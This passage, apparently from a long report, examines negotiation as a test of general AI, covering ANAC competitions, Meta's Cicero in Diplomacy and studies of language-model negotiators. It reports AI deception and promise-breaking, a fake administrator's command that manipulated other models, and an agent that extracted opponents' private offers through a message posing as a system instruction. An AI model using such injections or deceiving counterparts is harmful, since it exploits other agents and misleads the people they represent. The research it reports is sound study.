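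An example with invented numbers shows how much the last two claims differ. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being a general AI before the test, and that a general AI would pass 90% of the time. If half of all narrow systems would also pass, a pass raises the chance only to about 17%. A fail lowers it to about 2%, so failing is more informative than passing. If only one narrow system in twenty would pass, a pass raises the chance to 67%. Making shortcuts fail is therefore much more important than making the test resemble the whole of human life.

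A battery of weaker tests can provide equally strong evidence. If a system passed five tests that each let through half of the narrow systems, the chance that it has general ability would rise to 68%. This assumes that passing one test doesn't make a narrow system more likely to pass the others. Five tests that all reward fluent, confident writing would add much less, because one specialised strength might be enough to pass them all.

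It also matters what a system was built to do. Davidson and colleagues note that researchers designed older agents for one task, using carefully chosen data, whereas the abilities of language models emerge from training on vast amounts of mixed text. If Pilot and a general-purpose language model got the same score, the language model's score would be better evidence of generality, because nobody built it specifically to negotiate. But most of that evidence would come from the other things the model can do, such as programming or translating, and tests of those abilities belong in the battery too.

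### A skill worth measuring anyway

Negotiation would be worth testing even if the results revealed nothing about general AI. Baarslag and colleagues argue that many people avoid negotiating out of fear or lack of skill, and that this contributes to income inequality and political gridlock. They also expect household devices to renegotiate energy contracts, which would be too slow and expensive for people to do themselves. Dafoe and colleagues point to problems such as climate change, disarmament and preparing for pandemics, where failures to cooperate can cost trillions of dollars or kill millions of people. *Cooperative AI*, a summary from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues more broadly that scientists need to rethink AI as deeply social.

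But these stakes don't depend on general ability. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, raises the possibility that losses from failed bargaining will grow massively as the parties become more capable. It adds that catastrophic failures could happen among people using narrow but powerful AI tools. A program that could only negotiate electricity prices would matter a great deal if every home had one.

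A higher score isn't always desirable, either. Dafoe and colleagues warn that understanding what people want, and convincing them that you mean what you say, are as useful for threats as for promises. Pilot's false claims about its alternative could help it get a better deal at its partner's expense. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar split to the one among the four hypothetical sellers. In that earlier contest between programs and people, some programs won more points, while partners found others more likeable.

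### Compared with other tests of general AI

The oldest well-known alternative to negotiation as a test of general AI is the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced a more recent one, ARC-AGI, in 2019. In its original form, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

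| Test | Range of abilities | Ease of scoring | Resistance to memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing-style conversation | Wide, since the judge can raise any subject | Poor: the result depends on the judge and the time allowed | Good for answers, weaker for stock evasions |
| Original ARC-AGI | Narrow: finding a rule from a few examples | Very good: each grid is right or wrong | Good while the puzzles stay secret, though practice on similar ones can help |
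| Negotiation | Fairly wide if the cases vary | Mixed: payoffs are easy to add up, but people disagree about which to count | Good for answers, weaker for standard tactics |

Chollet deliberately made ARC-AGI narrow. Its puzzles need little outside knowledge, so a system can't make up for poor reasoning by having read more. This makes its results easier to interpret than negotiation scores, which also depend on knowledge of markets, manners and people. But a system can solve every puzzle without dealing with anyone who wants something different. The Turing test does involve another person, but the judge only tries to identify the machine, and the machine can pass by being vague or funny. A negotiator has to get the other person to accept specific terms, which it can't do with vague answers.

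Negotiation therefore tests something that the other two mostly leave out, but its scores are less certain. Designers can reduce this uncertainty by using unfamiliar cases, fixing the payoffs in advance and having skilled people play the same roles against the same opponents. They can't remove it entirely, because any score still depends partly on the opponent.

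## Competitions between negotiating programs

Researchers have held the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) every year since 2010. Entrants write programs, called agents, and the organisers run these against each other thousands of times. The first contest had 7 participants, while the 2025 one drew 142 researchers in 42 teams, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. ANAC fixes the payoffs in advance, repeats the same cases many times and publishes rankings, so Spohrer could have cited it for his negotiation milestone instead of the AT2017 call for papers.

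### What an agent knows and how it scores

Each case, or domain, has a list of issues, possible values for each issue, and a utility function for each side. The function is usually a weighted sum (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025, *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*). If an agent gives price a weight of 0.7 and delivery a weight of 0.3, an offer that rates 0.5 on price and 1 on delivery is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65 to it.

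The agent knows the deadline and its own utility function and reservation value, but not the other side's utility function or reservation value. In most leagues, its only evidence about those is the offers it receives.

The two agents follow the alternating-offers protocol. One makes an opening offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. A counteroffer cancels the previous offer and passes the turn back. If the agents haven't agreed by the deadline, each gets its reservation value.

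These rules are simple, but the number of possible offers can be enormous. The 2014 domains had between 10 and 50 issues, each with ten possible values. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) describes tests on the smallest version, which allows 10 billion offers.

In a standard tournament, every agent meets every other agent in a range of domains. For years the organisers ranked agents by their own average utility. They can also calculate the agreement rate, the distance from a fair solution such as Nash's, and the joint value, which ANAC calls social welfare. Social welfare was one of the two main measures in 2022, according to *ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes an agent that competed that year.

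The 2026 agent league also rewarded deception. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) gives a two-part scoring formula. One part is the agent's advantage, which is its gain over its reservation value divided by the most it could have gained. If the reservation value is 0.4, the best outcome is worth 1 and the deal is worth 0.7, the advantage is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

The other part is a share of one extra point. Each agent estimates the other's utility function, and the organisers rate the estimate's accuracy by comparing how it and the true function rank the possible outcomes. The ratings run from 0 for a completely reversed order to 1 for an identical one, and the agents split the point in proportion to them. An agent rated 0.8 against an opponent rated 0.4 gets 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.67 of the point. If its advantage is 0.5, its total is about 1.17.

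An agent therefore gains by inferring its opponent's preferences and by hiding its own. Two agents that fail to agree still divide the extra point, which is worth as much as the best possible deal. In principle, an agent that deceived very well but closed few deals could outscore one that closed many.

### Inside a typical agent

Most agents have a bidding strategy, which chooses what to offer, an opponent model, which estimates what the other side wants, and an acceptance rule. The bidding strategy usually starts from a target, the utility the agent is currently holding out for, and lowers it as time passes. A presentation of the 2025 results by Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag (2025), *Automated Negotiation League 2025*, includes a winning team's slides, which trace the standard rule for lowering the target to work by Faratin and colleagues in 1998. It can be written as:

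target = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × (1 − t^(1/e))

Here t is the share of the time used, and e controls how early the agent concedes. If the minimum is 0.4 and the maximum is 1, the target at half time with e = 1 is 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. With e = 0.2, the exponent is 5, and 0.5 to the fifth power is about 0.03, so the target is still about 0.98. With e = 2, the exponent is one half, and the target has already dropped to about 0.58.

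| Share of time used | Target, e = 0.2 | Target, e = 1 | Target, e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An agent does better by holding firm against an opponent that concedes early. Suppose two agents divide a fixed amount worth 1 and neither will take less than 0.4, so only 0.2 is in dispute. They can agree once their targets add up to 1. If a firm agent with e = 0.2 faces an early conceder with e = 2, they reach that point after about 93% of the time has passed. The firm agent gets about 0.58, which is its minimum of 0.4 plus nearly nine-tenths of the disputed amount. Two firm agents split the total equally, but only after 96% of the time has passed. If the negotiation has few rounds, agents that wait this long may miss the deal.

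The target determines how much the agent demands, but many offers may meet it. In the earlier sale with delivery, a seller who wants a gain of 20 can ask for 100 with slow delivery or 110 with fast. The buyer gains 20 from the first offer and 35 from the second. The seller's agent can't see the buyer's gains, but if the buyer keeps asking for fast delivery and concedes on price, the agent can guess which offer the buyer would prefer. A good opponent model can therefore help even a selfish agent reach an efficient deal.

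Under a common acceptance rule, an agent takes any offer worth at least as much to it as its own next proposal. An agent about to propose a deal worth 0.70 to itself would accept an offer worth 0.72. Other agents refuse good offers early on because they predict better ones.

RUFL, a joint winner in 2025, is one of the patient agents. Its designers assumed that opponents follow a concession rule like the one above. RUFL rejects offers and makes large demands for as long as it can, while fitting a curve to the opponent's offers. It uses the curve to estimate how far the opponent will eventually concede, and asks for about that much at the last step.

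Some much simpler agents also do well. MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers), for example, has no opponent model. It sorts every possible offer from best to worst for itself, then works down the list. It makes a new offer only if the opponent has made at least as many different offers as MiCRO has. Otherwise, it repeats a randomly chosen earlier offer. It accepts anything at least as good as the worst offer it is currently willing to make.

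Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that MiCRO came ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023. In a later analysis of the 2022 entries, MiCRO ranked best in game-theoretic terms, because it formed the most stable equilibrium when agents could switch to each other's strategies. MiCRO's inventors concluded that ANAC's traditional domains might be too simple to distinguish sophisticated agents. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues then adapted MiCRO to negotiations among several parties, where it beat the winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018.

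### Agents against agents

The organisers change the challenge in the main league every year. In 2025, one agent negotiated with several others in turn, and its payoff depended on the combination of deals it made. Florijn and colleagues give the example of Claire, who wants to see two friends on separate evenings but doesn't want to go out two days running. Tuesday is her best single evening, worth 0.7. Monday and Wednesday together are worth 0.9, while any pair that includes Tuesday is worth 0.3. If she offers the first friend Tuesday and the friend accepts, she can no longer get the 0.9.

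The computation needed to look ahead like this grows quickly. Three negotiations with 100 possible outcomes each have a million combinations, and five with 1,000 each have a million billion. RUFL, from Rutgers University, searches a tree of possible later deals to a fixed depth. SAC Agent, from the University of Tehran, sets how fast it concedes using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The two tied for first place with 0.399, the average of their results in the central role and as one of the other parties. UFunAtAgent, from Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology, came third with 0.382.

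Aydoğan and colleagues argue that ignoring future deals limits an agent's performance, but two of the agents they list as ignoring them, SAC Agent and UFunAtAgent, came joint first and third. Either looking ahead mattered less than the organisers intended, or the agents that tried it did it too badly to benefit.

The ranking may also depend on which agents take part. According to ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025), UFunAtAgent had only the 11th-best qualifying score of the 12 finalists. Its rise in the final is unlikely to be due to chance, because each finalist played the central role more than 21,000 times in each of two final runs. A change of opponents between the rounds could have caused it.

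For 2026 the organisers returned to single deals between two agents and added the reward for deception. In their example, Anna and Bart share a basket of fruit. Bart likes bananas best and Anna likes them least, but she pretends they are her favourite too. She then "gives up" the bananas in return for the cherries and apples, which she wanted all along. People used the same trick with the painting in the experiment by Gratch and colleagues.

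### Factories and board games

The supply chain league adds the problem of conducting many negotiations at once. According to ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League* (2026), each agent runs a factory in a simulated market and negotiates privately with other agents over the price and quantity of the materials it buys and the products it sells. Cheap materials are worth little to a factory that has already bought all it can use. The simulation penalises agents that fail to meet their contracts.

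The league has two tracks. In OneShot, products perish at the end of each simulated day, so an agent can treat each day almost separately. In Standard, agents can store products at a cost and negotiate delivery dates, so a purchase today may affect sales much later.

CostAverseAgent, Rchan and AlmostEqualAgent tied for first in the OneShot track in 2025, and AS0 won the Standard track. AS0 uses its expected manufacturing and storage costs to set the lowest price it will accept, so that each contract should add to its profit. Aydoğan and colleagues note that, for the second year in a row, the winners of both tracks relied on rules of thumb for this particular market instead of complex opponent models.

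From 2020, every finalist had been able to beat the previous year's winner. That began to change in 2025, when the 2024 OneShot winner, included for comparison, scored 1.0915, just ahead of the best new entry at 1.0896. The game hadn't changed, and designers could copy from earlier agents' published code. They may be approaching the limit of what is possible in that market, or they may just have had few new ideas that year.

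ANAC has also had a league based on the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate joint plans but do not have to keep their promises.

### Agents against people

The human-agent league began in 2017, the year of Spohrer's roadmap, and continued into the early 2020s on a platform called IAGO (Interactive Arbitration Guide Online). An agent on IAGO needs rules for its messages and facial expressions as well as its offers. Pilot, the 2020 winner described earlier, makes only offers that cover every item, to save time.

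According to Chawla and Lucas, Pilot improved on the sample agent the organisers gave entrants. The sample agent asked for favours early and used a successful request only to claim one valuable item. Pilot asked later, so it could follow a successful request with a complete offer that greatly benefited itself. When it returned the favour, it started from a reasonable offer and then gave up three more items. These tactics rely on people's sense of obligation, so they would not work against MiCRO, which only counts and ranks offers.

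ANAC revived the idea with a small trial at a conference in Montreal in August 2025. ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) reports that 27 people held 1,452 negotiations with agents over trades, groceries and survival tools on an island. The two sides exchanged only offers, with a limit of five minutes or 100 offers. They agreed in 40% to 49% of the negotiations, depending on the scenario.

The two people who shared the prize, Hossein Savari and Shota Takayama, had built SAC Agent and Rchan. They scored about 95 out of 100, but they had played 177 and 203 times, and only their best three results in each scenario counted. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary person would do. The published ranking covers only the people, so it doesn't show whether they negotiated better than the agents.

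The first full edition on the new platform was in 2026. ANAC's *Call for Submissions* allowed agents to send free text with their offers, and entrants could build an agent by editing a language model's prompts. The organisers planned to rank agents by their results against people recruited online, after an optional qualifying round against language models imitating people with different personalities. They gave separate awards for how much an agent gained and for what its partners thought of it.

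ANAC (2026) plans a league for 2027 in which an agent and a person team up to negotiate with a third party. The agent's role would be much closer to that of Spohrer's coach, because it would have to help its partner as well as negotiate with an opponent.

### Language models in the competition

The 2025 winners used tree search, reinforcement learning and hand-written rules. None used a language model to negotiate, and Aydoğan and colleagues mention language models only in their plans for 2026.

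ANAC announced the 2026 winners in Bremen on 20 August. In the practice tournaments before the finals, ChangAgent ranked first in the agent league and Closerv22 in the human-agent league, while LatticeOneshotAgent and HorizonAwareAgent led the two supply chain tracks. These rankings aren't a reliable guide to the official results, because neither supply chain leader was on the list of agents running in the official competition. The rankings also identify agents only by name, so they don't show whether a language model won or lost.

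A language model can also take part by writing an agent's code. Every 2026 league had an entry whose name began with "CodexAgent", which suggests that its designers used OpenAI's coding system Codex. These agents mostly did poorly in the practice rankings, coming eighth in OneShot, 18th in the human-agent league, 35th in the agent league, and last in Standard, below the organisers' sample agent. But it is unclear how much of the work, if any, a model did or how good its instructions were, and a few entries aren't enough to establish what the best current systems could achieve.

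Most evidence about language models as negotiators comes from elsewhere, including the separate competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025).

### What winning is evidence of

ANAC is good at measuring how well a program searches a huge set of offers without knowing what its opponent wants, and how well it times its concessions. Other researchers can repeat the measurement because the organisers publish the agents' code and the simulations use fixed utility functions. They can also run a new agent against winners from ten years ago, which isn't possible in contests between people.

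But the organisers do part of the negotiators' work in advance by listing the issues to negotiate. The buyer and seller in the earlier example never thought to ask about delivery, but an ANAC agent would have had it on its list. An agent can't suggest a longer warranty or a trial period if the organisers didn't include one, and in most leagues it can't ask the other side why it refused an offer.

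Enforcement is also automatic. An agent that reaches a deal gets the utility at once, and in the supply chain league an agent that breaks a contract pays a fixed penalty, so agents rarely have to decide whether to trust a promise. Relationships matter little in the main league. Agents met the same opponents several times in 2026, but the rules forbade them to store any information between negotiations. Relationships matter a little more in the other leagues. Pilot has to stay on good terms with one person through three negotiations, and a factory's behaviour can affect how its partners treat it later.

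The competition results can be explained without general AI. ANAC's stated aims are better strategies, shared scenarios and tools, and an agenda for research on automated negotiation. According to *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024), most of the agents, including winners, are rule-based. When the organisers change the challenge, people read the new rules and write another agent, so the designers do most of the adapting. RUFL, for example, can plan a series of deals but would need new code to run a factory.

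Narrow systems routinely win ANAC, so by the earlier calculation a win barely raises the chance that the winner is a general AI. It would be better evidence if one unchanged agent won every league and then won again the next year under rules its designers hadn't seen.

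## Diplomacy as a test of strategy and talk together

Deals take effect automatically in most of ANAC's leagues, but one league is based on the board game Diplomacy, in which players can break their deals. In the full game, players also write their own messages in ordinary language. Meta's program Cicero did well against people in this version in 2022, 14 years before the date on Spohrer's roadmap.

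### How the game works

Each of the seven players in Diplomacy controls one European power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A player with more centres can have more armies and fleets, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the 2022 paper on Cicero by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes the game, and its supplement gives fuller rules.

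Each turn, players first talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. A fleet can also carry an army across the sea. All units are equally strong, so an attack usually succeeds only if it has more support than the defence. Players can rarely advance far alone, and no agreement between them is binding.

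Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and Germany has one in Holland, and both want Belgium, which is empty. If both move there without support, neither gets in. England has a fleet in the North Sea that could support either side. France writes, "Support me into Belgium and I'll keep my fleet out of the Channel." England agrees.

If both keep their word, France takes Belgium by two units to one and England's south coast is safe. If England doesn't believe France, it sends its fleet to guard the Channel, and France gains nothing from a promise it meant to keep. If England believes France and France is lying, France takes Belgium with English help and, on the same turn, sails into the Channel beside London. That is France's best result for the turn, but England is unlikely to help again and can warn the other five players.

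### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Bakhtin and colleagues started with records of 125,261 games played on webDiplomacy.net. Players had exchanged nearly 13 million messages in 40,408 of these games. The researchers needed human games because they could not rely on a program that learned only by playing itself. An earlier program of that kind had reached superhuman strength in two-player versions of Diplomacy, but it did poorly in games with several people, even without any talk, because it didn't behave as human allies expected.

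Cicero began by predicting what every other player would do. A model trained on the human games estimated how likely people were to choose each action, given the board and the conversation so far. Cicero then adjusted the estimate for self-interest, using a rule of this form:

probability of an action ∝ human likelihood × e^(value to the player / λ)

A large λ keeps the prediction close to typical human behaviour, while a small one shifts it towards the actions that benefit the player most. Suppose the human model gives England an 80% chance of keeping a promise and a 20% chance of attacking, and attacking is worth 0.1 more to England. With λ = 1 the predicted chance of attack is about 22%, and with λ = 0.1 it is about 40%. Cicero repeated the calculation, updating each player's predicted behaviour in response to the others'. It gave a promise less weight when the sender would gain by breaking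 it, and had no separate lie detector for incoming messages.

Cicero then chose the orders with the highest expected value against these predictions, with a slight preference for orders that matched its messages. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce and changed its plan depending on the reply. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back too. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero put the chance of an English attack at about 90% and attacked first. When England asked it to abandon two exposed positions as part of the truce, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place.

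Cicero then based its messages on the plan. For each message, the planner supplied an "intent" listing Cicero's own planned orders and the orders the message should encourage the recipient to give, chosen from those the recipient was likely to give. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) turned the intent into a message. In the Belgian example, the intent would be France's move from Burgundy and England's support for it. Experts judged 93% of these messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% from a version that used only the conversation.

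Finally, Cicero filtered its messages before sending them. Sixteen classifiers checked for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removed messages that contradicted the plan, and a third removed those likely to leave Cicero worse off, such as one telling a neighbour about a coming attack. Cicero recalculated its intents whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest set at the end of the turn. Its messages were therefore largely honest when it sent them, but it could leave a planned attack unmentioned or change its plan afterwards.

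### The trial against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, against 82 people. The players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and the researchers didn't tell them which games included an AI until the trial ended. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

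Cicero's average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. Games stopped after the 1908 turns, and unless someone had won outright, each player's score was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. For example, a player with 8 centres would get about 25% if the others had 10, 8, 4, 4, 0 and 0. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so any points Cicero gained lowered its opponents' average. An average player would get a seventh, or 14.3%, and Cicero scored about 1.8 times that.

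This was a strong result against the people in that league, but Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that the format's time pressure made Cicero's occasional mistakes less noticeable. They expected longer negotiations to be harder. Cicero also modeled only how a conversation would affect the current turn, not how it might build or damage a relationship over the whole game.

### How much of the success came from talking

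A high score in Diplomacy can come from good tactics, good negotiation or both. Diplodocus, which Meta built for the version without messages, is one sign of how far tactics can go. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who also worked on Cicero, recalls that Diplodocus raised the level of skill in that version. He also describes a game in which it entered one of his home centres early, which players often treat as an act of war, and still finished in an extremely strong position.

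Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure strategy and talk separately. They first ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers, three of which could send messages and four of which could not. Depending on the game, the messages were normal, limited to game actions, or taken at random from old games. The best kind of message gained only 0.2 of a supply centre more than the random ones, a difference within the margin of error, whereas playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres.

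However, copies of one program are unusually good at predicting each other, so they may need to talk less than people do. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20, but its copies held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. The centre counts are more convincing evidence of its skill. As Austria it averaged 7.9 centres to the human players' 1.0, though as Italy it averaged only 4.1 to their 3.9.

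To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of talks. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then gave an order that the sender had suggested and that wasn't in the original plan. People's attempts to persuade other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's attempts to persuade people.

Distrust may explain part of the gap, because these players knew they were facing a bot and could identify it fairly well by the end of a game. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, but only 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet Cicero apparently broke its commitments less often, in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. These two rates are rough, because only about half of the broken commitments flagged by the automatic detector were real. People also told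 Cicero 273 deliberate lies and each other 45. They sent Cicero more messages, but they still lied to it more than twice as often per message.

Cicero's results therefore came mainly from tactics. Its messages were good enough to keep it in the game and coordinate some moves, but it was less persuasive than the people it beat. A benchmark that records only who won would not have shown this. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) similarly criticizes much of the later work on language models for focusing on the final result more than the negotiations.

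### Language models that play without special training

Cicero needed training for the game, and so did later systems such as *DipLLM* (2025), which adapts a general language model to the version without messages. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) instead built a harness, a program that connects an existing language model to the game. The harness describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and keeps a private diary for the model, and the model writes its own messages and orders.

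In their benchmark, the model under test plays France in 20 games, and a small model, Devstral-Small, plays the other six powers. The players exchange three rounds of messages before each set of orders, and games can last until 1925. The score is the number of years a model survives plus its final number of centres, with a bonus for winning early. For example, a model that survives all 25 years and ends with 16 centres scores 41.

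In an earlier version of the paper (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 41.2, followed by Moonshot's Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. Their margins of error were around three points, so their order is uncertain. Google's small Gemma 3 12B scored lowest with 29.4, about what a model would get for surviving to the end with four or five centres. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

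Models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between models' answers to all sorts of requests, tended to score higher in Diplomacy. The correlation was 0.65, which is some evidence that general ability helps in the game. But it leaves more than half of the variation in scores unexplained, and part of the correlation may come from better tactics. When Duffy and colleagues removed the messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 to 3.1 points. They suggest that o3's good relationships had made it less likely to attack its allies.

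Instructions also made a large difference. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with the basic prompt and nine of ten with one that urged it to attack. A model may therefore score low because it hasn't understood what the game rewards, rather than because it can't negotiate.

To see whether models kept their promises, the researchers had GPT-4o identify promises in eight games for each of four models and check them against the orders that followed. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The rates depended heavily on what a model had promised:

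| Model | Joint attack | Support for a unit | Defence pact | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 66% | 19% | 10% |
| Kimi-K2 | 62% | 72% | 49% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 74% | 34% | 25% |
| Mistral-Small | 78% | 76% | 29% | 23% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that models understand strategic costs and break the promises that would limit them most. Mistakes could also explain it. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while supporting another unit requires a correct order, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. The check counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so it can't distinguish betrayal, which takes skill, from incompetence.

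A further experiment put a model in charge of Turkey, with every other power hostile, and told it to improve relations. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason or fairness. The most effective method was a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey, which succeeded 31% of the time. It exploited a weakness in Mistral-Small, the model playing the other powers, and few human players would fall for it. The benchmark includes no human players, so even its best scores don't show whether a model plays at human level.

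### What a defender of the milestone can reply

If Spohrer had chosen Diplomacy as the test for negotiation, he could reasonably have said the milestone was reached in 2022. Cicero ranked well without any general ability, which contradicts the premise that narrow shortcuts can't succeed, at least in this game.

A defender of negotiation as a general test can reply that Diplomacy is one fixed game. The map never changes, the rules allow only a few kinds of order, and every player knows the others want supply centres, whereas a seller usually has to discover what a buyer wants. Cicero also wrote short messages and had learned from more conversations about this one game than any person could read. Adapting it to wage disputes would have required new data and a new planner.

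The game also leaves out much of what negotiators do. *Welfare Diplomacy* points out that the standard game is zero-sum. Allies can help each other for a while, but they can't increase the total score, so there is no joint value to measure. The paper proposes a version in which players also gain by investing in their own country's welfare. Kong, Yang and Hou (2026), in *TradeWar*, object that promises in Diplomacy are informal and that the test ends with the position on the board. In their simulation, countries sign trade terms that the program checks and carries out, and the score depends on how the deals later affect each economy.

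These are good objections to using Diplomacy as the test. A better test would use a range of unfamiliar cases, including some where both sides can gain, and would separately score what the talking achieved. However, the objection about heavy training has weakened somewhat since 2022, because general-purpose language models can now play the full game without such training, though Duffy and colleagues did not test them against people in their benchmark.

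## Language models as negotiators, against each other and against people

Besides playing Diplomacy, language models can haggle over a used chair or a job offer. Researchers have run more than 200,000 of these negotiations, mostly between models. In the few that included people, OpenAI's GPT-5 did about as well as business students who had just taken a negotiation course, and apparently better when they negotiated only over price. None of the main studies compares a model with professional negotiators.

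### From a conversation to a score

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts its benchmark from cases that business schools use to teach negotiation. In one of them, Top Talent, a recruiter and a candidate for a senior marketing job have to agree on seven issues, including salary, start date, location and holiday. Each side receives a private sheet with its preferences and its best alternative to a deal. The recruiter wants an early start and the candidate a late one, but both may prefer more work in the office, and if they discover this, they can agree on it without either side giving anything up. A special assignment is possible with only one of the three start dates, so they can't settle each issue separately.

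The two sides write to each other in ordinary language for up to six rounds. If they agree, each enters the terms in a fixed format, and a program checks that the two versions match and converts the terms into points. Suppose the candidate gets 70 points from a deal and could get 40 elsewhere, while the recruiter gets 80 and could get 60. Their gains are 30 and 20, so the joint value is 50 and the candidate has claimed 60% of it.

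Inferring terms from a conversation can lead to mistakes. A buyer who writes "I could see 95 working" may be making an offer or only thinking aloud. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by giving each model one command for sending a message and another for making an offer. Only the second commits the model to a price, so a program can record every offer and refusal without interpreting the conversation. This makes the scoring reliable but removes some of the ambiguity that human negotiators have to handle.

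Early benchmarks tested models that researchers had trained to negotiate. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues used Deal or No Deal, a game in which two parties divide a set of objects. In 2018, He He and colleagues introduced CraigslistBargain, in which buyers and sellers haggle, and built a model that chose its next move separately from its wording. Chawla and colleagues added CaSiNo, a set of campsite negotiation dialogues, in 2021. By 2024, general-purpose models could play such games without special training, and researchers set them against copies of themselves and against each other. Examples include the games by Davidson and colleagues and NegotiationArena by Bianchi and colleagues. According to Bergemann and colleagues, the models in these studies often accepted inferior offers, pursued their goals inconsistently and varied little in strategy.

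### A competition in writing instructions

Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan of MIT, with three colleagues, held a competition in which people from over 40 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents held more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT's announcement (GlobeNewswire, 2026), and the results appeared in PNAS in June 2026. *Advancing AI Negotiations*, an earlier version of the paper based on about 120,000 negotiations, describes the procedure. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between agents came from their instructions.

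Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, then saw how their agents did in an unfamiliar case, the sale of a table. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a tenancy agreement and a job offer. The chair sale involved only price, while the other two involved several issues. The organisers scored the agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the total value of the deal to both sides, the impression they left on the other side and the number of turns they needed.

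Warm agents did better overall. The organisers measured warmth by having GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for its emphasis on friendliness, sympathy and understanding of the other side, and one organiser checked a sample of the ratings. In the cases with several issues, warmer agents gained more for themselves and created more joint value, mainly because they reached a deal more often. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents claimed less than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more.

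One entrant told an agent called The Art of the Deal to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. Therapist 2.0 was told to build rapport as a therapist would, then use everything it had learned to get "every drop of value". It did well at reaching deals, claiming value, creating joint value and making a good impression, so an agent can evidently be friendly without offering generous terms.

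The advantage of warmth may depend on the model. The organisers used GPT-4o-mini, which was cheap enough to run overnight. In a later test by Zhang and colleagues, it closed only 52% of the deals that could have benefited both sides, while the strongest models closed nearly all of them. If warmth helps mainly by preventing failed talks, it would help those models less, and the smaller share of value that warm agents claim would matter more. Testing this would require a rerun with stronger models.

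The instructions for NegoMate, the overall winner, made the model write out its objectives, the importance of each issue and the point at which it would walk away before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Textbooks recommend the same preparation to people, who seldom have time to do it so thoroughly. Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, tricked other agents with a message that looked like a system instruction. The message told them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their final one, and promised that the sender wouldn't see the answer, so agents that obeyed gave away their private information.

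The organisers also had 259 entrants and volunteers hold 1,550 negotiations with the agents. These people's ratings of how the talks had gone correlated moderately (0.54) with ratings from other agents. The organisers estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 negotiations per agent, but with roughly 200 agents they had about eight each. The competition is good evidence about which instructions work on one small model, but it doesn't set a human standard because it mainly compares agents with one another.

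### GPT-5 against trained students

The best evidence about people comes from Zhu and colleagues, who recorded 167 negotiations by MBA students at an elite American business school and over 25,000 between models. Based on three comparisons, they describe the results as "AGI-level performance", meaning that a leading model matched or beat trained students.

| Case | Measure | Students | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
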